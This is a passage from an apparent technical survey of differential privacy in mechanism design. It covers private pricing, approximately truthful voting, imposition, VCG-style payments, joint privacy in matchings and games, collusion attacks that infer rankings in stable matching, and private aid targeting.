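| Price | Buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 4 | $4.00 |
| $1.01 | 1 | $1.01 |
| $3.01 | 1 | $3.01 |
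| $3.02 | 0 | $0 |

The best price is $1.00 and, as with the song priced at 70 cents, going even one cent above it loses much of the revenue, in this case three-quarters. A single bid can also change the best price. Without one of the $1 buyers, a price of $1.00 would earn $3.00 and a price of $3.01 would earn $3.01, so the best price would triple. In that smaller market, the high bidder could bid $2.99 instead of $3.01, bring the price back down to $1.00 and save $2.01.

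The exponential mechanism can choose the price from a menu, with revenue as the score. One buyer can change the revenue at any price by at most that price, so the sensitivity is the highest price on the menu. The seller must fix the menu before seeing the bids, because a price that was possible only for certain bids would reveal something about them.

Suppose the menu contains every whole cent up to $4.00, and ε is 1. A price's weight is then e^(revenue/8), with revenue in dollars. For the four original bids, every weight is between 1 and 1.65, so the choice is close to uniform. The average revenue is about $1.67, only slightly more than the roughly $1.50 from drawing a price uniformly at random.

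With 100 times as many buyers, 300 willing to pay $1 and 100 willing to pay $3.01, the best price is still $1.00, which now earns $400. Each cent below $1.00 lowers revenue by $4 and makes a price 0.61 times as likely to be chosen. Raising the price to $1.01 lowers revenue by $299 and makes it about e^37 times less likely to be chosen than $1.00. The mechanism therefore chooses $1.00 or a few cents less nearly every time, and revenue averages about $394.

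Roth gives a general bound for n buyers whose values lie between 0 and 1. If the prices on the menu are 1/n apart, rounding the best price down to the nearest menu price reduces total revenue by at most 1. The exponential mechanism adds a loss of at most 2 ln(n/failure probability)/ε. The table shows the result for 10,000 buyers and a 1% chance of failure.

| ε | Most a buyer can gain by lying | Most revenue lost |
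|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 277 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 2,764 |

If the buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best price is 0.5 and earns about 2,500. The guarantee limits the loss to about 11% of that revenue at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.01 the limit is larger than the revenue itself, so it guarantees nothing.

Roth compares this with the best exactly truthful auction then known, which loses revenue of order √n. At a fixed ε, the private auction's loss grows only with log n. But for the possible gain from lying to vanish as the market grows, ε must shrink, and at Roth's suggested value of 1/√n the loss is of order √n × log n, which is more than the exactly truthful auction loses. The better arguments for the private auction are that it resists collusion, is simple and extends easily to sellers with several products.

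### Honest voting

Elections have a harder incentive problem because voters normally cannot pay for influence. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates either is a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying. Gibbard later showed that randomness alone helps little. Any exactly truthful random rule, such as random dictatorship, must be a lottery over rules that each either look at only one voter's ballot or can elect only two of the candidates.

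In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (2010), Procaccia studied how closely these lotteries can approximate ordinary voting rules. With four candidates, his best approximation of plurality elects a candidate with, on average, two-thirds as many votes as the plurality winner.

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, instead allow voters to gain a small amount, G, by lying. They argue that a tiny gain may not be worth the discomfort of lying or the effort of working out which lie to tell. This relaxation doesn't help deterministic rules, because if a lie replaces a worse winner with a better one, a voter who values the worse at 0 and the better at 1 gains the maximum of 1.

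Randomised rules can do better. One of Birrell and Pass's rules is close to the general mechanism for a trusted counter. It sets ε = ln(1 + G) and bases each candidate's score on how many ballots would have to change for that candidate to win. In their other rule, a candidate's weight falls linearly to zero as that number rises. The table gives the approximate margins of victory that their bounds require for three candidates when G is 0.001.

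| Acceptable chance of a wrong winner | Exponential weights | Straight-line weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,800 ballots | 11,300 ballots |
| 1% | 10,600 ballots | 11,900 ballots |
| 0.01% | 19,800 ballots | 12,000 ballots |
| None | impossible | 12,000 ballots |

These margins do not depend on the number of voters. In an election with 100 million voters, 12,000 ballots are 0.012% of the total.

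The straight-line rule is good for incentives but poor for privacy. A candidate's chance can drop to zero, so the rule cannot satisfy pure differential privacy. It does satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ at most G/2, or 0.0005 here. This bound is 50,000 times 1/n, a level Dwork and Roth already consider very dangerous. Honest reporting requires only that one ballot cannot move much probability in total, whereas pure privacy also limits the relative change in the probability of rare outcomes.

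When one ballot could change the winner, an approximately truthful imitation of a voting rule cannot be accurate unless that rule is a dictatorship. Birrell and Pass prove that, for three candidates and G = 0.05, every such imitation of any other rule is wrong more than 30% of the time on at least one profile. By comparison, choosing a candidate at random is wrong 67% of the time.

Birrell and Pass also show that, with n voters and k candidates, only Gibbard's lotteries can have G below 1/(nk³). Their proof takes a rule whose G is below this bound and adds a small chance of picking one voter at random and favouring the candidates she ranks highest. A voter who misreports her ranking loses enough from this addition to cancel any gain under the original rule. The combined rule is therefore exactly truthful, so it must be one of Gibbard's lotteries, which means the original must be one too.

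The practical benefit seems small. Under ordinary plurality, if two candidates are evenly matched among 100 million voters, a voter who knows nothing more has about a 0.008% chance of deciding the result, so her expected gain from lying is already below the 0.001 that the random rule allows. The random rule's guarantee also covers a voter who knows every other ballot, but that is realistic mainly in committees, which are far too small for these margins.

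### If no report matters, why be honest?

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that the argument for honesty applies equally to lying. If no report has much effect on the outcome, every report, honest or not, is nearly the best choice. A particular lie may even be slightly better than honesty whatever everyone else does.

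In their example, 1,000 buyers each value a digital good at $1.20, the price can be $0.50 or $1.00, and buyers may report a value of either $0.70 or $1.20. Reporting $0.70 always makes the lower price more likely, so every buyer should lie. If they all do, the exponential mechanism almost certainly chooses $0.50, and the seller earns $500 instead of $1,000.

At ε = 0.1, a buyer gains less than a trillionth of a dollar by lying if all the others are honest, and about 0.6 cents if half the others are lying. Birrell and Pass would expect people to ignore such small gains, at least when lying is more trouble than the gain is worth. Nissim and colleagues want a mechanism that works even if people pursue every gain, however small.

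In the example, a buyer who reports $0.70 can still buy at $1.00. Roth answers the objection by making bids binding, so that everyone who bid at least the price must buy and nobody else may buy. An honest bid is then best at any given price, and a lie can help only through its slight effect on the price.

This reverses the result in the example. An honest buyer gains 70 cents at the low price and 20 cents at the high one, so the high price costs her 50 cents. If she lies, she misses the sale at the high price and loses the whole 70 cents. Lying reduces the chance of the high price by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can pay only if e^ε is above 70/50, or ε is above about 0.34. However, if the possible prices are closer together, a buyer who understates her value by a cent risks very little, so binding bids do not always make honesty exactly optimal.

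### Occasionally making lies costly

Nissim and colleagues turn this into a general method. After a mechanism chooses an outcome, people usually decide how to respond, for example whether to buy or which school to attend. The paper calls a restriction on that choice "imposition".

With probability 1 − q, their mechanism uses the exponential mechanism and lets people respond freely. With probability q, it ignores the reports and draws an outcome at random, but makes each person respond in the way that would be best if her report were true. A lie cannot influence this second draw, so it can only hurt the liar. Let c be the smallest expected loss from any lie in the second case. A lie gains less than 2ε in the first case, so honesty is strictly best if

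q × c ≥ 2ε.

A smaller ε allows a smaller q, but makes the exponential mechanism less accurate. The best balance is an ε of order √(ln n/n), where n is the number of people. The average result per person then falls short of the best possible by an amount of the same order, provided c and the number of outcomes stay fixed.

For example, suppose a city wants to build two schools on a street one kilometre long, with 11 possible sites 100 metres apart. Families report where they live, and the city wants to minimise the average walk. In the random draw, the city puts the schools on two neighbouring sites and assigns each family to the one nearer its reported address. If Alice lives at 400 metres but reports 200, and the city draws the sites at 200 and 300, she has to attend the school at 200 and walk 100 metres further than if she had told the truth. Every possible lie lengthens her walk by 100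 metres in at least one of the ten draws. As a fraction of the street's length, c is therefore at least 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.01.

The explicit guarantee is weak even for a large city. The average walk is at most 219 metres longer than the best possible with a million people, and at most 25 metres longer with 100 million. The city could build schools at 200 and 700 metres without asking anyone, and nobody would walk more than 300 metres. If people can live anywhere along the street, the mechanism deters only lies above a certain size, and the error bound is of order (ln n)/n^(1/3). With its stated constants, this bound beats fixed schools at the quarter points only above about 190 billion people.

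An additive error bound is also a poor guarantee when the best average walk is close to zero, as when nearly everyone lives at one of two addresses. *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) contrasts this approach with work by Fotakis and Tzamos, who keep the total distance within a multiple of the best possible. In their mechanism, anyone whose reported address becomes a facility site must use that facility.

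Imposition isn't enough to ensure honest reporting without a private mechanism. Suppose 100 buyers each value a digital good at $1.20, and the price can be 1 cent or $1. The seller usually charges whichever price would earn more according to the buyers' reports, choosing $1 in a tie. If everybody reports a value of 1 cent, the price is 1 cent and the seller earns $1. A buyer who told the truth would create a tie and raise the price to $1, which would cost her 99 cents. A small chance of a penalty for lying cannot outweigh that loss. A private mechanism limits how much a buyer can gain by lying, so an occasional penalty can be enough to deter it.

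The method doesn't apply to an ordinary election, because voters have no response for it to restrict once the winner takes office. It also fails when one report can greatly change the objective, as with revenue from selling a single item, or when there are too many outcomes, as in large matching problems. It can also lose the privacy it started with. If the city draws sites at 200 and 300 metres and sends Alice to 200, anyone who sees her go there learns that she reported an address closer to 200 metres than to 300.

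### Payments that make honesty exactly optimal

If participants can pay, a different remedy keeps the outcome private. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) builds on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the outcome with the highest social welfare and charges each participant for the loss that her report causes everyone else. Each participant then does best by reporting honestly, because her interests coincide with the group's. The exponential mechanism often chooses an outcome with lower welfare, but it does maximise something close to welfare.

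Entropy measures how random a lottery is. It equals −Σ p(o) ln p(o), which is zero if one outcome is certain and ln N if N outcomes are equally likely. When the score is social welfare W(o) and one participant can change it by at most 1, the exponential mechanism's lottery has the highest possible value of

average welfare + (2/ε) × entropy.

To see why, let Z be the sum of the mechanism's weights, e^(εW(o)/2), so that it chooses outcome o with probability x(o) = e^(εW(o)/2)/Z. Then W(o) = (2/ε) × (ln x(o) + ln Z). Substituting this into the expression above, for a lottery with any probabilities p(o), gives

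(2/ε) × ln Z − (2/ε) × Σ p(o) ln(p(o)/x(o)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one lottery is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two lotteries are the same, so the maximum is at p = x. Huang and Kannan take this argument from physics, where the same distribution describes particles at a given temperature.

The payments treat entropy as if it were the welfare of one extra participant. Let Z₋ be the sum of the weights when the mechanism leaves out Alice's report. Without her, the others' welfare plus the entropy term would be (2/ε) ln Z₋. Alice pays the difference between this and what remains when she takes part:

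payment = (2/ε) ln Z₋ − (others' average welfare + (2/ε) × entropy).

Her expected payoff is her own expected value minus this payment. That equals the expected total welfare plus the entropy term, minus (2/ε) ln Z₋. She cannot affect the last term, and the mechanism maximises the rest if she reports her true values. Honest reporting therefore exactly maximises her expected payoff, whatever the others report. Her expected payoff from honest reporting is also never negative, because she could report zero for everything and pay nothing.

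Suppose a group must choose between two projects, A and B. The others' values for each project add up to $10. Alice values A at 50 cents and B at nothing. Suppose also that ε is 1.

| Alice's reported value for A | Chance of A | Her payment | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50.0% | 0 | 25.0 cents |
| $0.50 | 56.2% | 1.6 cents | 26.6 cents |
| $1.00 | 62.2% | 6.1 cents | 25.1 cents |

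If she exaggerates, A becomes more likely, but her payment rises by more than the added chance is worth to her. As ε grows without limit, the probability that the lottery picks the outcome with the highest welfare approaches 1, and the mechanism becomes VCG.

### What it costs in welfare

The same formula limits the loss. The exponential mechanism's average welfare plus its entropy term must be at least the highest possible welfare, because choosing the best outcome with certainty has zero entropy. With N outcomes, entropy is at most ln N, so the average loss of welfare is at most

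(2/ε) × ln N.

A government choosing three hospital sites from 20 has 1,140 possible outcomes. If each citizen's values lie between 0 and 1, the average loss in total welfare is at most about 14 at ε = 1 and 141 at ε = 0.1. These figures include a factor of 2 that Huang and Kannan's printed bounds omit. With 100,000 citizens, total welfare could be as high as 100,000, so the loss is usually minor.

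Large assignments are much harder. If 100 companies bid for 100 oil fields and each gets one, there are 100! possible assignments, and the bound on the loss is 727/ε. Total welfare is at most 100, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require an ε of about 73, which is too large to give meaningful privacy. Huang and Kannan prove that the required ε must grow with the number of companies. To keep the expected loss within n/10 for n companies, any private mechanism needs an ε of at least order log n, even if it isn't designed to encourage honesty.

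A similar result holds for a government buying roads to connect k cities as cheaply as possible, where each possible road has a different owner. To keep the expected total cost within k/24 of the minimum, ε must be at least of order log k. In both problems, the ε that the exponential mechanism needs grows at the same rate as the lower bound, so requiring exact or nearly exact truthfulness as well as privacy raises the necessary ε by at most a constant factor.

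A computer can run the mechanism quickly and exactly for the road network. For the oil fields, drawing an assignment with exactly the right probabilities seems intractable, so Huang and Kannan use a fast approximation. With it, participants may gain slightly by lying, and the privacy guarantee requires a small δ.

The lower bound for the oil fields assumes that everyone can see the whole assignment. It doesn't apply under joint differential privacy, which requires only that the results the other companies receive, taken together, reveal little about a company's bid. Joint differential privacy can also limit how much a company gains by lying.

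### Keeping the payments private

Payments can leak information too. Bob's payment depends on how his report affects everyone else, including Alice, so it may reveal something about her values. Publishing the payment without noise would break the privacy guarantee.

Every payment lies between 0 and 1, so changing Alice's report changes Bob's payment by at most 1. If each participant sees only their own payment, Huang and Kannan add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each one. Bob sees the outcome and his own payment, so Alice's total privacy loss to him is 2ε. If several participants compare their payments, the losses add up. If all n payments are public, each needs noise of scale n/ε, because Alice's report could change every one of them.

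The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't affect incentives for participants who care only about their average payoff. But it can be much larger than the payments. At ε = 1, the noise on a private bill has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the original payment is at most 1. With 100 participants and public bills, the standard deviation is 141. In the project example, Alice's fair price is 1.6 cents, but the noise could lead to her being charged two dollars or being paid two dollars.

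Some risk of overpaying is unavoidable under pure differential privacy. If a participant were certain to pay nothing when she placed no value on the outcome, the mechanism could never charge her, however much she valued it.

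## Matching and allocation, where each person must learn their own result

In the oil-field auction, a good assignment required an ε that grew with the number of companies, but the proof assumed that everyone could see the whole assignment. Many allocations don't have to be that public. A patient needs to know only her own appointment time, and a driver only her own route. If people learn only their own results, private mechanisms can be much more accurate, although the guarantee then covers less.

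### Why an accurate allocation can't be public

*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) starts with an example in which there are two kinds of goods, with enough copies of each for everyone. Each person values one kind at 1 and the other at 0. The best allocation gives everyone the kind they want, so it reveals each person's preference.

Suppose an observer thinks each person is equally likely to want either good, sees the full allocation, and guesses that everyone wanted what they got. As with Alice's ballot, pure differential privacy caps the chance that the guess about any one person is right at 73% for ε = 1 and 52.5% for ε = 0.1. So on average, at most that share of people can get the good they want, while handing out the goods by coin flip would satisfy 50%. These limits hold even if there are enough copies of each good for everyone.

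Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, proposed joint differential privacy for problems like this. Let M(x)₋ᵢ be the results that mechanism M gives to everyone except participant i. M is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every participant i, every two profiles x and y that differ only in i's report, and every set S of possible results for the others,

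Pr[M(x)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

Alice's own result can depend on her report in any way, but everyone else learns little about her report even if they pool their results. In the example with two plentiful goods, giving people what they ask for satisfies the definition with ε = 0, because Alice's request doesn't affect anyone else's result.

The protection ends if other people see what Alice receives. If the two goods are medicines for different illnesses, a neighbour who sees her prescription learns her illness, however small ε is. Joint privacy therefore suits appointment times better than school places, which classmates can see.

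### Prices on a billboard

A mechanism can achieve joint privacy by publishing a single message, as if on a billboard, that satisfies ordinary differential privacy. Each person then works out her own result from the message and her own report. Hsu and colleagues prove that any such mechanism is jointly private with the same ε and δ as the message.

To see why, suppose only Alice's report changes, and take any set S of results for the others. Which messages lead to results in S depends only on the others' reports, so this set of messages stays the same. Ordinary differential privacy limits how much the probability of any fixed set of messages can change, so it also limits how much the probability of S can change.

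In Hsu and colleagues' mechanism, the message is a history of prices. Suppose a clinic has 100 morning appointments and plenty in the afternoon, and each of 120 patients values a morning at 1 and an afternoon at something less. The clinic raises the price of a morning from zero until only 100 patients still want one. The 20 who drop out are those who lose least by coming in the afternoon, so total value is as high as possible. If the price stops at 0.15, a patient who values an afternoon at 0.9 knows she has an afternoon appointment, and one who values it at 0.5 knows she has a morning. Nobody pays these prices, which only coordinate the patients.

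The general method adapts an auction that Kelso and Crawford published in 1982. There are n buyers, k kinds of goods and s copies of each, and all values lie between 0 and 1. Every price starts at zero. The algorithm cycles through the buyers in a fixed order and simulates their bids. Each buyer who holds nothing bids on the good whose value to her most exceeds its price. The s most recent bidders for a good hold its copies, and its price rises by a small step α after every s bids. At the end, each buyer holds the good that is best for her at the final prices, to within one step.

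Such an allocation has nearly the highest possible total value. Each buyer already has her best option, so no other allocation could give her noticeably more value minus price. An allocation with a much higher total value would therefore have to hand out goods with a higher total price. That is impossible, because every good with a price above zero has run out.

### Noisy bids and early stopping

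The private version keeps a noisy running count of the bids on each good, because the prices depend on the buyers' reports only through these counts. The counter adds noise to blocks of bids, so its error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the auction's length. A buyer can find out which good she holds by replaying her own bids against the published history.

The noise has to hide all of a buyer's bids together, and a buyer could bid about 1/α times on every one of the k goods. To limit this, the algorithm stops once fewer than about αn of the n buyers are still looking for a good. No price can rise above 1, so a good in demand attracts about s/α bids in total. Each such good has s holders, so there can be at most about n/s of them, which makes about n/α bids altogether. If at least αn buyers bid in each round, the auction can last only about 1/α² rounds. Each buyer bids at most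 once per round, and so at most about 1/α² times in total.

The counting errors are then of order 1/(α²ε), ignoring logarithms. An error could let more buyers claim a good than there are copies, so the algorithm holds back about that many copies of each good. This uses up at most an α share of the supply if s is at least of order

1/(α³ε),

again ignoring logarithms. Under this condition, the total value is very likely to be within αn of the best possible. The loss comes from the copies held back, the buyers still searching when the auction stops, and the size of the price steps.

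The guarantee is useful only if there are fewer copies of each good than buyers, since otherwise everyone can have their favourite. With ten kinds of goods, α = 0.1, ε = 1, a 5% chance of failure and the paper's explicit constants, the required supply is below the number of buyers only when there are more than about 320 billion buyers. The theorem describes how the required supply grows, but it offers no useful guarantee to a clinic.

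The same approach works for people who want several goods, as long as raising the price of one good never makes a buyer give up another whose price stayed the same. Economists call this condition gross substitutes. It rules out a buyer who wants a left shoe only if she can also get the right one. Without it, prices that match supply to demand may not exist.

### When goods are scarce

If there are only a few copies of each good, other people's results can reveal Alice's preference even when her own result stays secret. Hsu and colleagues prove this by dividing the buyers into groups of s + 1, each with two goods of its own and s copies of each good. Alice values one of her group's goods at 1 and the other at 0, and her preference is the secret. The other s members of her group are "spies", who all prefer the same one of the two goods, chosen at random, and value it at only 1/(4s).

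If Alice wants the other good, every spy gets a copy of the one they prefer. If she wants the same good as the spies, s + 1 people want s copies. Alice values it far more than the spies do, so the best allocation leaves one spy without a copy. The spies learn what Alice wanted by comparing what they received.

To protect her, the mechanism would often have to give a spy nothing even when there were enough copies for everyone. Each time, this would waste 1/(4s) of value in a group of s + 1 people. Hsu and colleagues show that when ε and δ are below 0.1, no jointly private mechanism can reliably keep the average loss per person to 1/(16s(s + 1)) in every market. If one could, a simple guessing rule based on the spies' results would recover more than 61% of the secrets in a large market, but the privacy guarantee allows less than 58%. For an average loss of α, s must therefore be at least of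 order 1/√α.

The gap between the two results is large. For a loss of 1% per person and ε just below 0.1, the lower bound rules out only one or two copies of each good, while the algorithm needs about ten million, even before counting constant and logarithmic factors. Hsu and colleagues left open how many copies are necessary.

Publishing accurate prices is also unsafe if there is only one copy of each item. When two people want the same item and nothing else, its price has to rise until one of them gives up. Anyone who reads the prices can then see which item they wanted.

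### Why joint privacy alone doesn't make people honest

Ordinary differential privacy limits what anyone can gain by lying, but joint differential privacy doesn't, because Alice's report can have any effect on her own result. In the clinic, the patient who values an afternoon at 0.9 could claim it is worthless to her. She would then get a morning without paying for it.

Honesty is nearly optimal if the mechanism also gives each person the best result available to her, given what everyone else is doing. Alice can then gain by lying only if her lie changes what the others do, and joint privacy keeps that change small. Stable matchings and equilibria of games both give each person such a result, at least approximately.

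### School places

A matching of students to schools is stable if no student and school would both rather have each other than what they have now. Among stable matchings, one is best for every school. Schools can reach it by making offers in order of preference, while each student keeps her best offer so far.

Students can gain by misreporting their preferences in this procedure. Suppose two schools, North and South, have one place each. Alice prefers North and Bob prefers South, but North ranks Bob first and South ranks Alice first. North offers its place to Bob and South offers its place to Alice, so both students get their second choice. If Alice instead claims that she would rather go nowhere than to South, South offers its place to Bob, who gives up his place at North. North then offers that place to Alice, who gets her first choice.

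In *Approximately Stable, School Optimal, and Student-Truthful Many-to-One Matchings (via Differential Privacy)*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2014) run this procedure with public admission thresholds. Each school starts by requiring the highest possible score and lowers its threshold while it has places to fill. Each student goes to their favourite among the schools whose thresholds they meet. Schools adjust their thresholds using noisy counts of how many students each has attracted, so officials can publish the thresholds on a billboard with ordinary differential privacy.

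If the thresholds are fixed, a student does best by reporting her true ranking, and her report can hardly affect the thresholds. If she values schools on a scale from 0 to 1, she can therefore gain at most ε + δ by lying. Alice's lie worked because one refusal changed which students both schools would admit. In a large school, one refusal has almost no effect. Earlier research on large markets had typically assumed that rankings were random and shown that most participants had little to gain by lying. Kannan and colleagues' guarantee covers every student and any set of rankings.

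The drawback is that up to a share α of each school's seats may go unused even though students want them, because each school holds back seats to avoid admitting too many students. The matching is otherwise stable, meaning that no student misses out on a school she prefers while that school admits someone it ranks below her. Compared with the best stable matching for schools, a school may get fewer students, but it ranks any student it gains above any it loses.

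With m schools, each school's capacity must be at least of order √m/(εα), ignoring logarithms, where α is the maximum fraction of seats left empty. For 100 schools, ε = 0.1 and α = 5%, this gives 2,000 seats per school. If no student lists more than k schools, √k replaces √m, so lists of five schools reduce the requirement to about 450. However, the proof's constants make the guarantee useless at this scale. With 50,000 students, scores up to 1,000, a δ of one in a million and a 5% chance of failure, each school would have to hold back more than 90 million seats, even at ε = 1.

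### Recommended play in large games

In *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) define a mediator as an adviser that collects information from people who choose to use it and suggests an action to each, which they may ignore. A traffic app that recommends routes to drivers is an example.

The mediator could try to compute a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only her own action. But a driver who gives a false destination or doesn't use the app may change the advice that everyone else receives. Kearns and colleagues (2012) illustrate this with people choosing between the beach and the mountains. Someone who prefers the mountains gets a payoff of 10 if everyone goes there and 5 if everyone goes to the beach. These payoffs are reversed for someone who prefers the beach. Payoffs fall as fewer people choose the same place, so everyone going to the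 beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains.

Suppose the mediator sends everyone to the place that the minority prefers, and chooses the mountains in a tie. If 501 people prefer the mountains and 500 prefer the beach, everyone goes to the beach. If one person who prefers the mountains doesn't use the mediator, it counts 500 on each side and sends the others to the mountains. She goes there too and doubles her payoff. Yet her choice of destination has almost no direct effect on anyone else.

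Joint privacy removes most of this power. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the mediator computes an equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than η by changing her action. If everyone else uses the mediator and follows its advice, a player who does otherwise can gain at most about η + ε + δ, plus the probability that the computation fails. This bound holds regardless of the players' preferences and their beliefs about each other.

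The general result requires the game to be large, meaning that one player's action changes any other player's payoff only slightly, for example by 1/n among n players. The mediator simulates many rounds of play in which each player sees noisy payoffs and shifts towards actions that would have given her a higher payoff. The average of these rounds is close to a correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator randomly draws a plan for everyone and no player can gain by departing from her part, given what she can infer from it about the others' actions.

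With k possible actions, the 2015 analysis gives an equilibrium error η of order k/(ε√n), ignoring logarithms. A smaller ε means more noise and a worse equilibrium, while a larger one gives each player more influence over the others' advice. A player's possible gain from deviating is of order ε + k/(ε√n), which is smallest when ε is √k/n^(1/4). With two actions and a million players, that gain is about 0.09 before constants and logarithms, and halving it takes 16 times as many players. At a fixed ε, no jointly private method can get the equilibrium error much below 1/√(n log n) for all large games, so the dependence on n is close to the best possible.

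This mediator must be able to verify what people tell it, as when a hospital tests the blood types of people who join an organ exchange. People can stay away, but they can't lie. Without verification, someone who lies might receive more useful information, because advice in a correlated equilibrium carries information about what others will do.

*Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (Rogers and Roth, 2013) allows players to lie as well. In a congestion game, the delay on a road depends only on how many drivers use it. The paper's mediator computes a Nash equilibrium, so an honest driver's route is nearly the best response to the routes the others actually take, and knowing more about those routes would hardly help her.

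The mediator simulates drivers taking turns to switch routes whenever switching would save them enough time, judging by noisy traffic counts. One switch barely affects anyone else, so a driver who has just switched has no reason to switch again until many others have. This limits how often any driver switches, and therefore how much noise the counts need. A driver can work out her recommended route from the history of the counts and her own destination, so this is another billboard mechanism.

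If one more driver changes a road's cost by at most about 1/n, and that cost is never more than 1, the possible gain from lying or ignoring the advice is of order

L × (m × (ln n)^2.5 / n)^(1/4),

where m is the number of roads and L is the most roads in any route. This tends to zero as the number of drivers grows, but slowly. With 1,000 roads and a million drivers, the formula gives 92% of the highest possible cost of a trip, even without its constant. The cost of privacy here is an approximate equilibrium, in which some drivers could still find a slightly better route.

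*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) extends the method to games in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and a few totals of everyone's actions. It also lets the designer aim for an equilibrium that does well on a chosen linear objective, whereas the earlier mediators might select a bad one.

Some incentive to lie is unavoidable. Kearns and colleagues give an example with two travellers. The first has a favourite destination but would slightly prefer to be alone there, and the second wants to join the first. In the only equilibrium, both go to the first traveller's favourite destination. The first traveller can always gain a little by lying about the favourite, which sends the second somewhere else.

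### Learning rankings from repeated matchings

Joint privacy among students doesn't hide their choices from schools, which see who enrols. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Attacks on Stable Marriage*, study how much one side of a matching can learn when its members pool what they see over many runs. In their hospital example, n applicants always submit their true rankings, while n hospitals with one post each collude and change their rankings between runs.

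The hospitals can discover the first choice of an applicant, Alice, under any stable matching algorithm. If all of them rank her first, she must get her favourite, because otherwise she and that hospital would prefer each other to their partners. Repeating this once for each applicant reveals every first choice.

If the algorithm has hospitals make the offers, they can learn every applicant's full ranking in n² runs. To find Alice's second choice, the hospitals submit rankings in which her first choice ranks her last and all the others rank her first. Her first choice finds a match before it reaches the end of its list, so it never makes her an offer. She gets offers from all the others and keeps the best one, which is from her second choice. The hospitals can then find her third choice in the same way.

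Applicants sometimes reveal less when they make the offers. If their first choices are all different, everyone gets their first choice immediately, and the hospitals learn nothing more by changing their own rankings. But if all applicants have the same ranking, n runs of any stable algorithm reveal all of the applicants' rankings.

To see what happens between these extremes, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues simulated attacks with the honest side making the offers. They used 1,006 artificial sets of rankings with 100 participants on each side. In at least half of these cases, the attack recovered at least the first quarter of each ranking for half the honest participants. In most cases, it recovered at least the first three-quarters of at least one honest participant's ranking.

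The researchers also used data from eight years of a university's project allocation, in which 31 to 51 students a year each ranked five of 56 to 155 projects. The attack recovered all five choices for most students. In three of the years it recovered every choice, and in three others it missed one to four choices in total. The test isn't entirely realistic, because they filled in the rest of each ranking at random and added copies of a student to make the two sides equal.

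The attack requires everyone on one side to collude and the other side to keep the same rankings over many runs. That is unlikely in a yearly national match with mostly new applicants. The attack is a more serious threat to a platform that often rematches the same people.

Kannan and colleagues' private thresholds would not prevent the simplest leak of a student's preferences. If every school admits Alice, she enrols at her favourite, and the schools can see where she went. Any mechanism that gives people their first choice whenever it is available reveals that choice to whoever provides the place.

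### Aid when needs are unknown

A clinic can ask its patients what each appointment is worth to them, but an aid agency may have to pay to find out who needs help, which leaves less money for aid. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compares two ways to allocate a limited number of grants privately. The agency can choose the neediest individuals, or choose the neediest groups, such as villages, and help everyone in them.

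In this model, each person has a welfare score between 0 and 1, and a grant raises it by a fixed amount, up to a maximum of 1, so money given to someone near the maximum is partly wasted. To target individuals, the private mechanism chooses a cut-off score using noisy counts of how many people fall below different scores. It sets the cut-off cautiously to avoid exceeding the budget, which may leave some grants unused. It tells each person only whether she qualifies. This is another billboard mechanism, so it satisfies joint privacy. To target villages, the agency estimates the share of people in each village who are well off, adds noise, and gives grants first to the villages where the noisy share is lowest.

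Helping whole villages works better when the budget is small, data are expensive, average welfare is low or individual need is hard to predict. It also works better when villages differ greatly, because where someone lives is then a good predictor of whether she needs help. Earlier studies without privacy reached similar conclusions. Jacobsen and Kohli find that the level of privacy has little effect on which approach is better, and that the extra loss from privacy becomes negligible in large enough populations.

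A rough calculation suggests why. If an agency surveys 100 people in a village where half are well off, sampling error alone gives its estimate of that share a standard deviation of five percentage points. Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, so adding it raises the total to 5.2.

The two approaches differ more in what they hide. Jacobsen and Kohli worry that receiving an anti-poverty grant can itself reveal that someone is poor and expose her to shame or jealousy. Joint privacy doesn't prevent this if the neighbours notice the grant. When the agency targets villages, its choice depends on people's welfare only through the noisy estimates, so if everyone already knows who lives where, it can publish the full list of recipients and still satisfy ordinary differential privacy.

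## Participants who put a price on their privacy

The incentive results so far assume that people care only about the outcome, but people who also value their privacy may lie to protect it. In *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, Xiao (2012) showed that this can happen even when a mechanism is both exactly truthful and differentially private.

### A private, truthful mechanism that gives people a reason to lie

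Suppose a town's residents vote on whether to build a clinic at one of two sites, North or South. The town adds random noise to North's lead and chooses North if the noisy lead is zero or more. The noise equals k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|/2), which gives ε-differential privacy because changing one vote moves the lead by 2. A vote for a site can only help that site, so the rule is exactly truthful for people who care only about where the clinic goes.

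Suppose ε is 0.1 and, of the other residents, 600 vote for North and 400 for South. Alice prefers South. South's chance of winning is about 23.3 in a million if she votes for it and about 21.1 in a million if she votes for North. Lying lowers South's chance by about 2.2 in a million.

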